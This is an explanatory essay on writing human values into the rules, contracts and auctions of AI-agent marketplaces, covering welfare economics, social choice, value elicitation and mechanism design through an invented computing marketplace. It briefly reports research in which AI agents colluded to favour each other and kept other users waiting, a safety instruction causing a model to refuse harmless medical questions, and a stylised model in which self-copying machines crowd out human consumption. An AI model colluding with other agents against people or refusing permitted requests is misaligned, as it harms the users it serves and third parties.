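# Writing human values into the rules and contracts of AI-driven markets

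## Markets, mechanisms and contracts: the background

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as bidding, negotiating or paying. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. When agents deal mostly with other agents, a sale can close before a human has looked at it. This raises an old question about markets in a new setting, which is how to keep trade good for the people it affects, including those who took no part in it. One answer is to write social values into the rules and contracts the agents trade under. Most of the terms for discussing this idea come from economics, and they are easier to follow with an invented marketplace as an example.

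Suppose the marketplace sells hours on fast computers, access to data sets, and services such as translation that other agents perform. A hospital's research group, an advertising firm with a large budget and a student with a very small one each have an agent there. All day the agents bid, trade places in the queue and pay one another, often a few cents at a time, while their principals do something else. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes similar dealings. In one of its scenarios, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for a payment from the other in a currency made for agents, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more.

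### How much agents trade today, and on whose terms

AI agents already trade, but not much. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reported that the chief executive of Visa told investors in October 2026 that purchases by agents remain "very small" beside the rest of its business. In July, its rival Mastercard had cited an estimate that agents mediate 0.4% of the world's online purchases by number and 0.2% by value. Forecasts of the market's size in 2030 vary widely, from $5 trillion down to a tiny fraction of that.

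Card networks are a poor fit for the marketplace, where many purchases cost less than a dollar. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives a standard online card rate in the United States as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent purchase would be about thirty times the price. A protocol called x402 is meant to avoid this problem. The agent requests a paid resource, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent then signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar, and an intermediary called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network fee.

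x402 carries little genuine trade for something people describe as an economy. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million payments on the blockchain Base over 280 days ending in June 2026, worth $44.1 million in all, or about 32 cents each. They classed 21% of the payments as fictitious, because the money went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop, and another 64% as internal transfers between linked wallets. Since the facilitators cover the fees, anyone can inflate the count almost for free. Genuine trade was worth between $187,861, the amount shown to have reached an identifiable service, and $20.3 million, the amount that nobody can prove was manufactured.

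The agents' ability to strike a deal is probably not the bottleneck. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on its Claude models spent a week trading the real belongings of 69 employees. They haggled in ordinary language and closed sales without anyone's prior approval, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, so the experiment is little evidence of how agents fare among strangers who want to cheat them.

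Several bodies set the terms, each for a different part of the process. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes how the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, governs two of the main protocols that agents use to reach tools and one another. Shops also try to set terms. In *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) recount how Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser can shop on Amazon for its user, and won an order blocking the browser. A federal appeals court threw out the order in August 2026, reasoning that the user is the one who enters the store, but the case continues. A shopper who sends an agent gets back a short list and cannot see which products the agent dropped or whether a seller paid for a place on the list. Anthropic concluded that the legal framework for AI models that transact on people's behalf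 does not yet exist.

### Three places to put a value

Suppose the marketplace's users agree that urgent medical computing should not wait behind advertising. Reaching such an agreement is hard and has to come first. They could then put that value in the agent, by having the advertising firm instruct its agent to give way to hospitals. They could put it in a contract, an enforceable agreement between particular parties, under which the firm gives up its computing hours for a fee whenever the hospital declares an emergency. Or they could put it in a rule that binds everyone, such as one requiring the marketplace to reserve a tenth of its hours for medical emergencies.

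Relying on the agent is a problem because the principal picks the agent. If one firm's agent holds back from a shared resource and its competitors' agents do not, the competitors take more, which is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places the controls in the shared framework. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise a similar worry about bargaining. A principal often does best by sending a negotiator who is in no hurry to agree, and can choose a software negotiator's preferences almost at will. If every principal chooses a stubborn one, deals that would have helped both sides fall through. Project Deal provides some evidence against this worry. Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether an item sold or at what price, once Anthropic had allowed for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. The race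 to the bottom is so far a theoretical possibility, but Project Deal was one small, friendly market and cannot rule it out.

A contract has more force, but it binds only those who sign it. When the firm and the hospital swap hours, the student's job may slip down the queue, yet the student is not a party to their contract. The firm and the hospital also cannot foresee everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the ideal contract as one that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and explain why people can almost never write one.

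Economists call a set of rules that apply to everyone, together with their enforcement, an institution. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) adopts the economist Douglass North's definition of an institution as a "humanly devised constraint that structures human interaction". A mechanism is narrower. It is a rule that turns what participants report or do into an allocation and payments. The marketplace's auction is a mechanism because agents submit bids, the highest bidder gets the hour, and a formula sets what that bidder pays. The auction, the registration of bidders, the penalties for fraud and the office that hears complaints together make up an institution.

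Institutions change behavior by changing incentives rather than preferences. *Alignment as Institutional Design* gives the example of property rights, which do not make people less greedy but make theft less profitable than trade. Similarly, if the advertising firm has to pay more for jumping the queue than it gains, its agent will stop doing so, even if its instructions never mention hospitals. This approach is attractive because it does not require knowing what goes on inside anyone's agent, but someone must still detect the queue-jumping and charge for it.

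Interest in the idea has grown quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists updating market mechanisms for AI participants and developing new ways for agents to make contracts among its priorities, but expresses doubt that existing institutions will adapt fast enough. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues more generally that the alignment of a population of agents depends on the institutions around them as well as on each model. It also warns that formal rules can produce unintended forms of organisation, and that researchers still know little about how agents respond to rules.

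### What a perfect market would achieve

The classic case for leaving markets alone, rather than adding values to them, rests on the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s. Under the first theorem, voluntary trade in a complete and perfectly competitive market leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can become better off unless somebody else becomes worse off. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, a market is complete when people can make every possible trade, including trades in future goods and in effects on third parties. It is perfectly competitive when trading costs nothing, everyone has the same information, and no participant has power over prices.

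The theorem's guarantee of efficiency is limited, because very unequal splits can be efficient. Suppose the marketplace has 100 computing hours and 100 data passes, and only two buyers, the student with 10 credits and the advertising firm with 90. Each spends half its credits on hours and half on passes, takes prices as given, and has no other use for credits. Together they spend 50 credits on hours and 50 on passes, so each hour or pass costs half a credit. The student gets 10 of each and the firm gets 90 of each. This is efficient, because any extra hour for the student would have to come from the firm. But an equal split is efficient too, and so is one that leaves the student with nothing. The theorem does not rank these splits, and the starting budgets determine which one the market reaches.

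One can write down what this market maximises. If *u* measures how well each buyer fares (here, the square root of hours times passes), trade leads to the allocation with the highest value of

$$10 \log u_{\text{student}} + 90 \log u_{\text{firm}}.$$

This formula is a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes for a group by how well each member fares. Its weights are the buyers' budgets, so a market with no stated values still works as though it had some, and those values favour buyers with larger budgets.

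The second theorem offers a remedy: given certain technical conditions on people's preferences, a perfect market will reach any efficient division that society prefers if starting wealth is distributed suitably. If the student and the firm each start with 50 credits and then trade, they reach the even split. Society can therefore pursue fairness by setting budgets and leave the rest of the allocation to market prices. This division of labour is appealing, and several of the mechanisms now proposed for agents start from it.

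The fairness of equal budgets depends on the market being close to perfect, and Project Deal is a useful check. Every participant's agent began with $100. In some runs, Anthropic gave part of the group a weaker model without telling them, and those people did worse. Across all runs, the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12. People rated the fairness of their deals almost identically whichever model had represented them. Skill at haggling would earn nothing in a perfectly competitive market, because everyone would face the same price, but it earns quite a lot in a market for second-hand items such as snowboards, even when budgets are equal.

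Other conditions fail too. Buyers and sellers rarely have the same information. Candelon and colleagues describe a test by Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. A dozen eggs at one shop had four different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79, and only the seller could see them all. Instacart said its price tests were limited and randomised, and ended them. Market power is also a concern, because Ling and colleagues found a single dominant facilitator on each of the two blockchains they studied. Agents should reduce trading costs, because they can search and compare prices with less effort than people can.

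Agents also break the theorems' assumption that buyers know what they want, because an agent has only an imperfect version of what its principal wants. Hadfield and Koh separate two effects. At given prices, the principal ends up with the wrong goods, and if the errors add up across many buyers, prices also drift away from what people value. The second effect disappears if the market is large and the errors are independent and average out to zero, but agents that run on the same few models would plausibly make the same mistakes. An earlier version of the chapter describes a starker case, a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot reliably tell the fast-copying machines from the useful ones, the fast-copying machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model is stylised and not a forecast, but it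 shows that prices alone do not necessarily keep an automated economy working for people.

### Why a loyal agent can still do harm

Even if every principal has an agent that understands its wishes completely and acts on nothing else, the agents' deals can harm others. For example, if the advertising firm's agent pays 5 credits to jump the queue and saves the firm time worth 8, the firm gains 3, but the hospital's job finishes late, which costs the hospital 20. Economists call the hospital's loss an externality, an effect of a deal on someone who is not party to it.

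In a complete market the harm would not occur, because the hospital could pay the firm, say, 10 credits to wait, and both would be better off. This requires a way to make the offer in time and enough money to fund it. If the delayed job belongs to a student with only 2 credits, the student cannot offer enough, however much the delay matters to them.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran simulations very close to this example. Several agents competed for a cheap "fast lane" of computing time, and an agent could pay a fee to guarantee its place. In some runs, two agents began favouring each other and kept the rest waiting, although nobody had told them to. Warnings and instructions to behave fairly were often not enough when exploitation was still advantageous and nothing in the environment enforced the instructions. This is probably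 the best direct reason for looking beyond the agent, though the queue and its stakes were only simulated.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity. When the resource had room for only one of them and the agents could form groups, it overloaded in about 92% of rounds, yet the most successful agents won about 84% of the time. Agents that held back earned the points in overloaded rounds, so the winners were mostly not the ones causing the overload. The experiment shows that private success and collective failure can occur together, but not that one causes the other. The models were also tiny and old, and Johnson wrote the group-forming procedure by hand.

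Loyal agents can also fail people through neglect. For example, a public list of fraudulent sellers in the marketplace would be a public good, because it would protect every buyer, including those who paid nothing towards it. Each agent serves its principal best by letting others pay, so the list may never be created, even if all the principals would gladly have shared the cost.

A rule could deal with each of these cases: a charge for jumping the queue, a reserve of hours for emergencies, a levy to pay for the list. But "urgent medical work goes first" becomes a rule only when someone has defined "urgent" in terms the marketplace can check, and the advertising firm then gains if its agent can pass off its jobs as medical. The hospital, the firm, the student and the marketplace's operator, who may earn a fee on every sale, would each draft the definition differently. This raises the questions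 of which values people can write down as rules that agents will actually follow, and who chooses those values and their wording.

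## Turning disputed values into a stated objective

If the marketplace's operator reserves a tenth of its hours for medical emergencies, the hospital gains while the advertising firm and the student wait longer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight the operator gives each of them. A social welfare function makes these weights explicit, so the operator can look for the rule that scores highest.

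### Three formulas

Write $u_i$ for how well user $i$ fares, with $n$ users in all. The three best-known functions are the utilitarian sum, the Nash product (after the mathematician John Nash) and the worst-off rule, which simplifies an idea of the philosopher John Rawls:

$$W_{\text{sum}} = u_1 + \dots + u_n, \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = u_1 \times \dots \times u_n, \qquad W_{\text{worst}} = \min(u_1, \dots, u_n).$$

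Suppose the operator can divide some hours between the firm and the student in two ways. A lopsided split leaves the firm at 10 and the student at 2, and a closer split leaves them at 6 and 5.

| | Lopsided split (10, 2) | Closer split (6, 5) | Better split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 11 | lopsided |
| Product | 20 | 30 | closer |
| Worst-off | 2 | 5 | closer |

The lopsided split has the higher sum because moving to the closer one would lose the firm 4 and gain the student only 3. The closer split has the higher product because the student's level would rise to two and a half times what it was, while the firm's would fall by two-fifths. The closer split also does better under the worst-off rule, where only the student's level matters as long as the student is behind.

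Two options with equal sums can have different products. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option that gives everyone 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sum is the same, but the product is higher when everyone gets 2. The perfect market in the previous section maximised a weighted sum of logarithms, which is equivalent to maximising a Nash product weighted by budgets. If everyone's budget is equal, this is the same as maximising the plain product.

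These rankings depend on how welfare is measured. If someone measures the student's welfare in units a tenth the size, the splits become (10, 20) and (6, 50). The closer split now has the higher sum, and the lopsided one does better by the worst-off rule, although nothing has changed for the student. The closer split still has the higher product, at 300 against 200, but the product also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to the student's original figures gives (10, 12) and (6, 15), and the lopsided split then has the higher product, at 120 against 90. So the sum requires a common unit, the worst-off rule requires comparable levels, and the product requires an agreed zero, such as each user's welfare without a deal.

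### Why rankings are not enough

The operator could try to avoid such measurements by asking the users only to rank the possible rules. Suppose there are three: a reserve for emergencies, a plain auction, and equal shares.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | reserve | auction | equal shares |
| Firm | auction | equal shares | reserve |
| Student | equal shares | reserve | auction |

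In majority votes, the reserve beats the auction, the auction beats equal shares, and equal shares beat the reserve, each by two to one. The majority's preferences are circular, although each user's own ranking is consistent. The operator can exploit this by choosing the order of the votes. An operator who earns a fee on every sale, and so wants the auction, can get it by first putting equal shares against the reserve and then putting the winner, equal shares, against the auction.

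The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
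- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no procedure that works from rankings alone is guaranteed to meet all five conditions whatever people want. The theorem does not imply that every vote will end in a cycle, but it is still a serious matter for designers who use majority votes as a training target for AI.

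According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took the theorem as proof that populist democracy is impossible, while the economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings contain too little information. Sen's reading is more useful to anyone who has to write a rule, because it suggests adding information beyond rankings.

There are less drastic solutions, each of which gives up one of the conditions or changes the question. If the users disagree only about how large the reserve should be, and each likes a proposal less the further it is from their preferred size, majority voting produces no cycles, and the preferred size of the middle user wins. Some evidence suggests that deliberation can bring people's preferences closer to this pattern. The operator could also give up independence and use the Borda count, which awards points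 for each place in a ranking. With 3, 2 and 1 points, the three rules above tie at 6 each, which seems to reflect the situation fairly. However, a user can help a favourite by insincerely ranking its main rival last.

Independence is stricter than it sounds. It rules out favoring divisions in which nobody would rather have another person's bundle. Checking for envy means asking whether people would prefer to swap bundles, and the swapped division is an "irrelevant" third option in a comparison of two others.

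Grading can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If users grade each rule from "terrible" to "excellent", ranking the rules by their median grade satisfies versions of all five conditions. Arrow accepted late in life that his framework had left out this possibility. But users must mean roughly the same thing by "good", and if their grading standards differ enough, a similar impossibility result applies.

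The most powerful way around Arrow's impossibility theorem is to compare how strongly different people are affected. Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not help unless those strengths can be compared between people. Arrow had ruled out such comparisons because he thought it made no sense to add up magnitudes in different people's minds. Allowing them makes it possible again to maximize total welfare or the welfare of the worst-off person. People make such comparisons all the time, as when a hospital treats a stroke before a sprained wrist, so a blanket refusal seems too strict. Still, someone has to decide that an hour's delay to a scan matters, say, twenty times as much as an hour's delay to an advertisement, and that number is itself a disputed value.

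### When freedom and unanimity collide

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) shows that no procedure can guarantee a result for every possible set of preferences while respecting unanimous preferences and giving at least two people the final say over at least one private matter each. This conflict arises even with only two people.

His example, which Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* retells, involves one copy of a scandalous novel. Mr Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Mr Lewd read it. Mr Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and failing that would read it himself. If each man decides what he himself reads, Prude's choice puts "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and Lewd's puts "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the preferences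 form a cycle again.

Knowing how strongly each man feels does not resolve the conflict, because Prude does not have the final say over his own reading if Lewd's strong feelings can override him. The conflict depends on the two men caring about each other's reading, so a rule could disregard preferences about other people's private affairs, but this would mean giving up some outcomes that everyone would prefer. A rule could also let people trade their rights. Prude and Lewd would both be happier if they signed a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd leaves it alone. This is the obvious solution in a marketplace full of contracts, although someone would have to check that Prude reads the book.

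The same thing could happen to the marketplace. Suppose it promises to let each principal control what its own agent buys and to adopt any change that every principal prefers. If principals care about one another's purchases, as competitors do, it may be unable to keep both promises.

### Preferences, text and structured values

So far the inputs have been preferences or scores, regardless of how people formed them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the damage happens at this input stage, before anyone combines the inputs. They distinguish three ways of representing what people care about.

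The most common way to turn disputed values into a stated objective is to record people's preferences, as markets, school-choice systems and most methods of training AI models do. Critics mainly object that a preference mixes values with everything else that affects a choice, including impulse, addiction and social pressure. When someone puts a career before relationships, the record looks the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Economists have tried to correct for this, for example by excluding choices made under addiction, but deciding which choices to exclude requires a judgment about what is good for people, which cannot be derived from the preferences themselves.

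Preferences also leave out reasons. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, and another ranks them the other way round because abuse drives people out of the debate. The two groups could argue about this and perhaps change each other's minds. A system that has just their rankings can only weigh one against the other, as though the dispute were a matter of taste.

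AI companies have instead written values down in ordinary language, as in a list of principles for a model to follow. Edelman and colleagues imagine a model instructed to be helpful and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't specify whether helping means giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining only the ideas. Adding "but be safe" to the instruction after an accident may make the model refuse harmless medical questions. Free text can also include slogans, which may express a considered position or just membership of a camp.

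This criticism is fair but limited, because the exam is a thought experiment and not a test of how often models misread such instructions. Edelman and colleagues also exempt law from it, because law has precedents and procedures for settling what its words mean. That suggests that much of the problem is the lack of a procedure, which one can add to a text. "Urgent medical work goes first" would be a much better rule if the marketplace had someone to hear disputes over the word "urgent".

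Edelman and colleagues propose what they call thick models of value, which impose a structure on what can count as a value, much as grammar constrains sentences without dictating what anyone says. A thick model might accept only criteria that people regard as part of living well, and leave out means to an end such as "acquiring wealth". It might require a norm to be rooted in a community's practice, or a new value to correct a specific mistake in an old one. Edelman and colleagues would like to use such models in markets, for instance to pay suppliers according to how much their users benefit. But they describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations, so its failures are harder to assess than those of the established methods they compare it with.

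### Moral Graph Elicitation

The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which three members of the same team had designed earlier. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried it on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and one about what weapons the January 6th rioters had used.

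First, a chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. When people replied with a rule or a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then tried to separate criteria that matter in themselves from merely practical ones. For someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, opening hours are a practical criterion, but a setting that allows intimacy is part of the purpose of the evening. The chatbot summarised the result on a "values card", and 97% of participants reached this step.

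The next step was to find out which values people judged to be wiser than others. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the wiser value no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other or balances it against something else. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who move from one value to another. In the parenting case, someone who used to instil discipline might realise that they wanted a sense of achievement, and that sparking curiosity is a better way to reach it. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser.

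When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values, forming a network called the moral graph. They ranked its values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives a value more credit for beating one that has itself beaten others. The exercise took a typical participant 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle.

This improves on collecting slogans, and it also seems able to pick up relevant experience. The value that came up most often among people who had had or considered an abortion rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a plain vote count. This is encouraging, but it is only one value in one scenario.

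### What the 89% agreed to

The best-known result, as Edelman and colleagues summarise it, is that 89% of participants found the process and its output fair, even if their own value did not win. The original question was narrower. Participants saw their own value in the graph beside two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether their value's position was fair. Elsewhere in the paper, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the 89% as people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winner ahead of their own. That would be a much stronger finding, because someone can think a fair process ranked their value second and still believe they were right.

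One published interview shows that a participant can approve a value without agreeing that it should apply to everyone. The interview with a participant opposed to abortion produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which said ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this for Christians but objected to it for everyone else, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card was personal and would not guide conversations with all users. The participant repeated that it was acceptable "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them and ended the interview. The value then went into the shared graph. The graph attaches values to contexts, which may limit the damage, but the disagreement over whose religion deserves support was no longer visible.

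The method also creates some of the agreement it finds. It instructs GPT-4 to make each move between values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. They also leave a conflict out of the graph when no balancing value resolves it, which happened about 4% of the time.

The marketplace would probably do worse than 4%, because an hour of computing that goes to the hospital cannot also go to the student, whereas a chatbot can give religious advice to one user and secular advice to another. Klingefjord and colleagues expect questions that are basically about who wins and who loses to appear as cycles in the graph, which their process cannot resolve. They suggest using separate models for different users or another method, such as voting, which again runs into Arrow's theorem. So a moral graph might help the users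 agree on what makes a medical job urgent, but probably not on how many hours of computing that urgency is worth.

### Are preferences more neutral?

Defenders of preferences can reply that a thick model gives too much power to whoever designs it. Someone has to decide that acquiring wealth is only a means, or that "Abortion is murder" is a slogan for a deeper value, though the person who said it may regard it as the value itself. Recording preferences requires no such decisions, and people do not have to justify what they want to an interviewer. Arrow similarly thought that the only ground for overriding unanimous preferences was "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

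AI researchers have made the same kind of claim for their training methods. Leike and colleagues (2018) describe learning from human feedback as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided there is enough feedback (quoted in Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, 2026). Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. They judged that 82% of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for values and that 79% never defined values. Such judgments are partly subjective, but their readers agreed with one another at least three-quarters of the time on both questions.

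Edelman and colleagues reject the claim of neutrality because people could be asked to make infinitely many comparisons, and choosing which ones to ask about already takes a theory of what matters. Halpern and colleagues give a more concrete reason for doubt. Many AI models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the standard way of turning those choices into scores amounts, under idealised conditions, to a voting method called the Borda count. This method favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate. The scores can also shift when someone adds near-copies of an existing answer. These are substantive choices, though probably few of the engineers who made them thought they were picking a voting system.

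Defenders of preferences can answer part of this well by asking better questions. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under mild assumptions, to recover the pattern of preferences and then maximise any chosen welfare function. Someone would still have to choose that function, but the choice would be explicit. The method would also not address spite or changing preferences, two of the problems that defenders of preferences themselves acknowledge, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).

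Neither approach is neutral, because a thick model depends on the designer's judgment about what counts as a value, and a preference-based method depends on the designer's choice of questions and formula. Preferences are much more practical for dividing computing hours, because the agents already express them in every bid and nobody has to be interviewed. But a bid also reflects the bidder's budget, so a marketplace must account for budgets before treating bids as a neutral record of what people want.

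## Budgets, prices and auctions that carry a fairness rule

A bid can be misleading in two ways. The bidder may have a large budget but little need, or it may bid more or less than the hours are worth to it. Economists have made more progress on the second problem, and their results also show limits on what can be done about the first.

### Making honesty pay

If the winner of an auction pays its own bid, every agent has a reason to bid less than its value, and the hours may go to the agent that best guesses the others' bids. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed charging the winner the second-highest bid instead. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a small test auction in which three agents value an item at 40, 65 and 90. If they all bid those amounts, the third agent wins and pays 65. It would still pay 65 if it bid 70 or 200, but if it bid below 65 it would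 lose the auction and miss a gain of 25. The second agent could win only by bidding above 90, and it would then pay 90 for an item it values at 65. Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that a bidder's own bid never affects the price it pays, so bidding above or below its value can only hurt it.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully. In Vickrey's auction, this holds whatever the others bid. A weaker version requires only that truthful reporting be best on average when the others are truthful too. Designers usually also require individual rationality. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) defines this as each trader being at least as well off taking part as staying out.

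The revelation principle, a basic result in mechanism design, shows that a mechanism in which participants bluff can't achieve more than one that makes it best for them to tell the truth. Suppose two agents bid in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each does best to bid half its value if the other does the same. The marketplace could instead ask both for their values and charge the winner half of what it reported. Honesty would then be best on average, because the rule already halves each report, and the outcome would be the same as before. This conversion works for any mechanism whose participants play it as well as they can, so a goal that no truthful mechanism can reach is out of reach for every other mechanism too.

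The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies this kind of reasoning to voting. It covers any rule that picks one of three or more options from people's rankings, without using chance, and lets every option win under some set of rankings. If people may hold any ranking, then either one person always gets their favourite or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting. The marketplace therefore cannot remove tricks such as ranking a favourite's main rival last by replacing the Borda count with a better voting rule. It can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by narrowing the range of preferences people may have. A vote on the size of the medical reserve does this if everyone likes a proposal less the further it is from their ideal. Payments also do this because everyone prefers to pay less, and Vickrey's auction relies on that preference.

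Payments are not enough when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation. Aldridge states the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem of 1983, which shows that if the possible valuations overlap, no mechanism can guarantee at once that every worthwhile trade happens, that honesty is each side's best strategy, that both sides take part willingly, and that nobody has to subsidise the deal. This holds even if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average.

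Suppose, for example, that an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. The marketplace can charge the buyer the seller's reported cost, 40, and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, 100. Neither side then gains by lying, because neither can influence the amount it pays or receives if the trade goes ahead. But someone has to supply the 60 difference, which is the whole gain from the trade.

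A designer therefore has to choose what to give up, such as honesty in ordinary haggling or consent when participation is forced. In a market with many traders, Aldridge's best-known way around this tradeoff is a mechanism by the economist Preston McAfee, which sometimes cancels the trade with the least to gain and uses the excluded bids to set prices for the rest. Losing one nearly worthless trade is a small sacrifice for honest bids and a balanced budget, so the theorem is less of a problem in a busy marketplace than in a deal between two agents.

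All of these results assume that participants find their best strategy. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) observes that AI agents replace the theory's perfect maximiser with a learning system. In *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four language models bid in second-price auctions, and the models often failed to bid their true value. They did better when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide whether to stay in. Explaining why honest bidding was safe helped a great deal, while prompting the models to think about their opponents' beliefs made their bids worse. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers expected newer ones to master these auctions soon. Still, a marketplace that cannot choose its users' agents has good reason to prefer a format in which honest bidding is obviously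 the best strategy.

### Charging for harm

Vickrey's price can also be read as a charge for the harm the winner does to the other agents. The winner in the test auction pays 65 because, without it, the item would have gone to an agent that values it at 65. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms extend this idea to more complicated allocations by charging each participant for the loss that its participation causes everyone else.

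In the earlier example of a queue for computing time, going first is worth 20 credits to the hospital and 8 to the advertising firm. The hospital goes first and pays 8, the value the firm loses by waiting. The firm could go first only by claiming a value above 20, and it would then pay 20 for something worth 8. If a more urgent deadline made going first worth 30 to the firm, it would go first and pay 20, which would be the better outcome. The hospital gains nothing by exaggerating, because its own claim does not affect what it pays. This works only if the marketplace keeps the payment. If the firm's 20 credits went to the hospital, the hospital could profit by overstating its losses.

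Many of the people a deal harms are not bidding. A public authority can estimate the harm to them and add it to the price, which economists call a Pigouvian charge. Suppose a computing job costs 8 credits to run, and the pollution from its electricity does 3 credits' worth of harm to the neighbours. With the charge, the job costs 11 credits, so an agent drops the job if it is worth 10 but goes ahead if it is worth 12. The agents don't have to care about the neighbours or be given instructions about pollution, because they only need to respond to the price.

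The internet company Cloudflare lets website owners charge AI agents for each visit. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, compares this to a Pigouvian charge, since heavy automated traffic imposes costs on the sites. The comparison is only partly right, because a Pigouvian charge equals the harm, whereas a website owner can ask for whatever agents will pay. A site with unique content could charge far more than the traffic costs it.

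The larger weakness is that charges based on bids measure harm in money. The firm would pay at most 2 credits for pushing back a student who has only 2, and the rule would count this as the full harm. Harm-based charges make agents take account of other people, but in proportion to those people's budgets.

### The equal-budget market

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose giving users equal budgets, using an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people who divide an island's resources by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells. In the version for agents, every user receives the same amount of a special currency. The users' agents, which are not themselves for sale, then bid for computing power, data sets and priority slots from a shared pool. Ideally, the size of each bid reflects how much the user wants the item.

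Dworkin judged the result by the envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's bundle and leftover currency to their own. People may still end up with very different bundles because they want different things, but not because some of them started with less.

Suppose there is one unit of computing and one unit of data, both divisible. User A values all the computing at 8 and all the data at 2, while user B values them at 6 and 4. Half a unit is worth half as much.

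| Budgets (A, B) | Prices (computing, data) | A gets | B gets | Welfare (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 5/6 of the computing | 1/6 of the computing, all the data | 6.67 and 5 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | all the computing | all the data | 8 and 4 |

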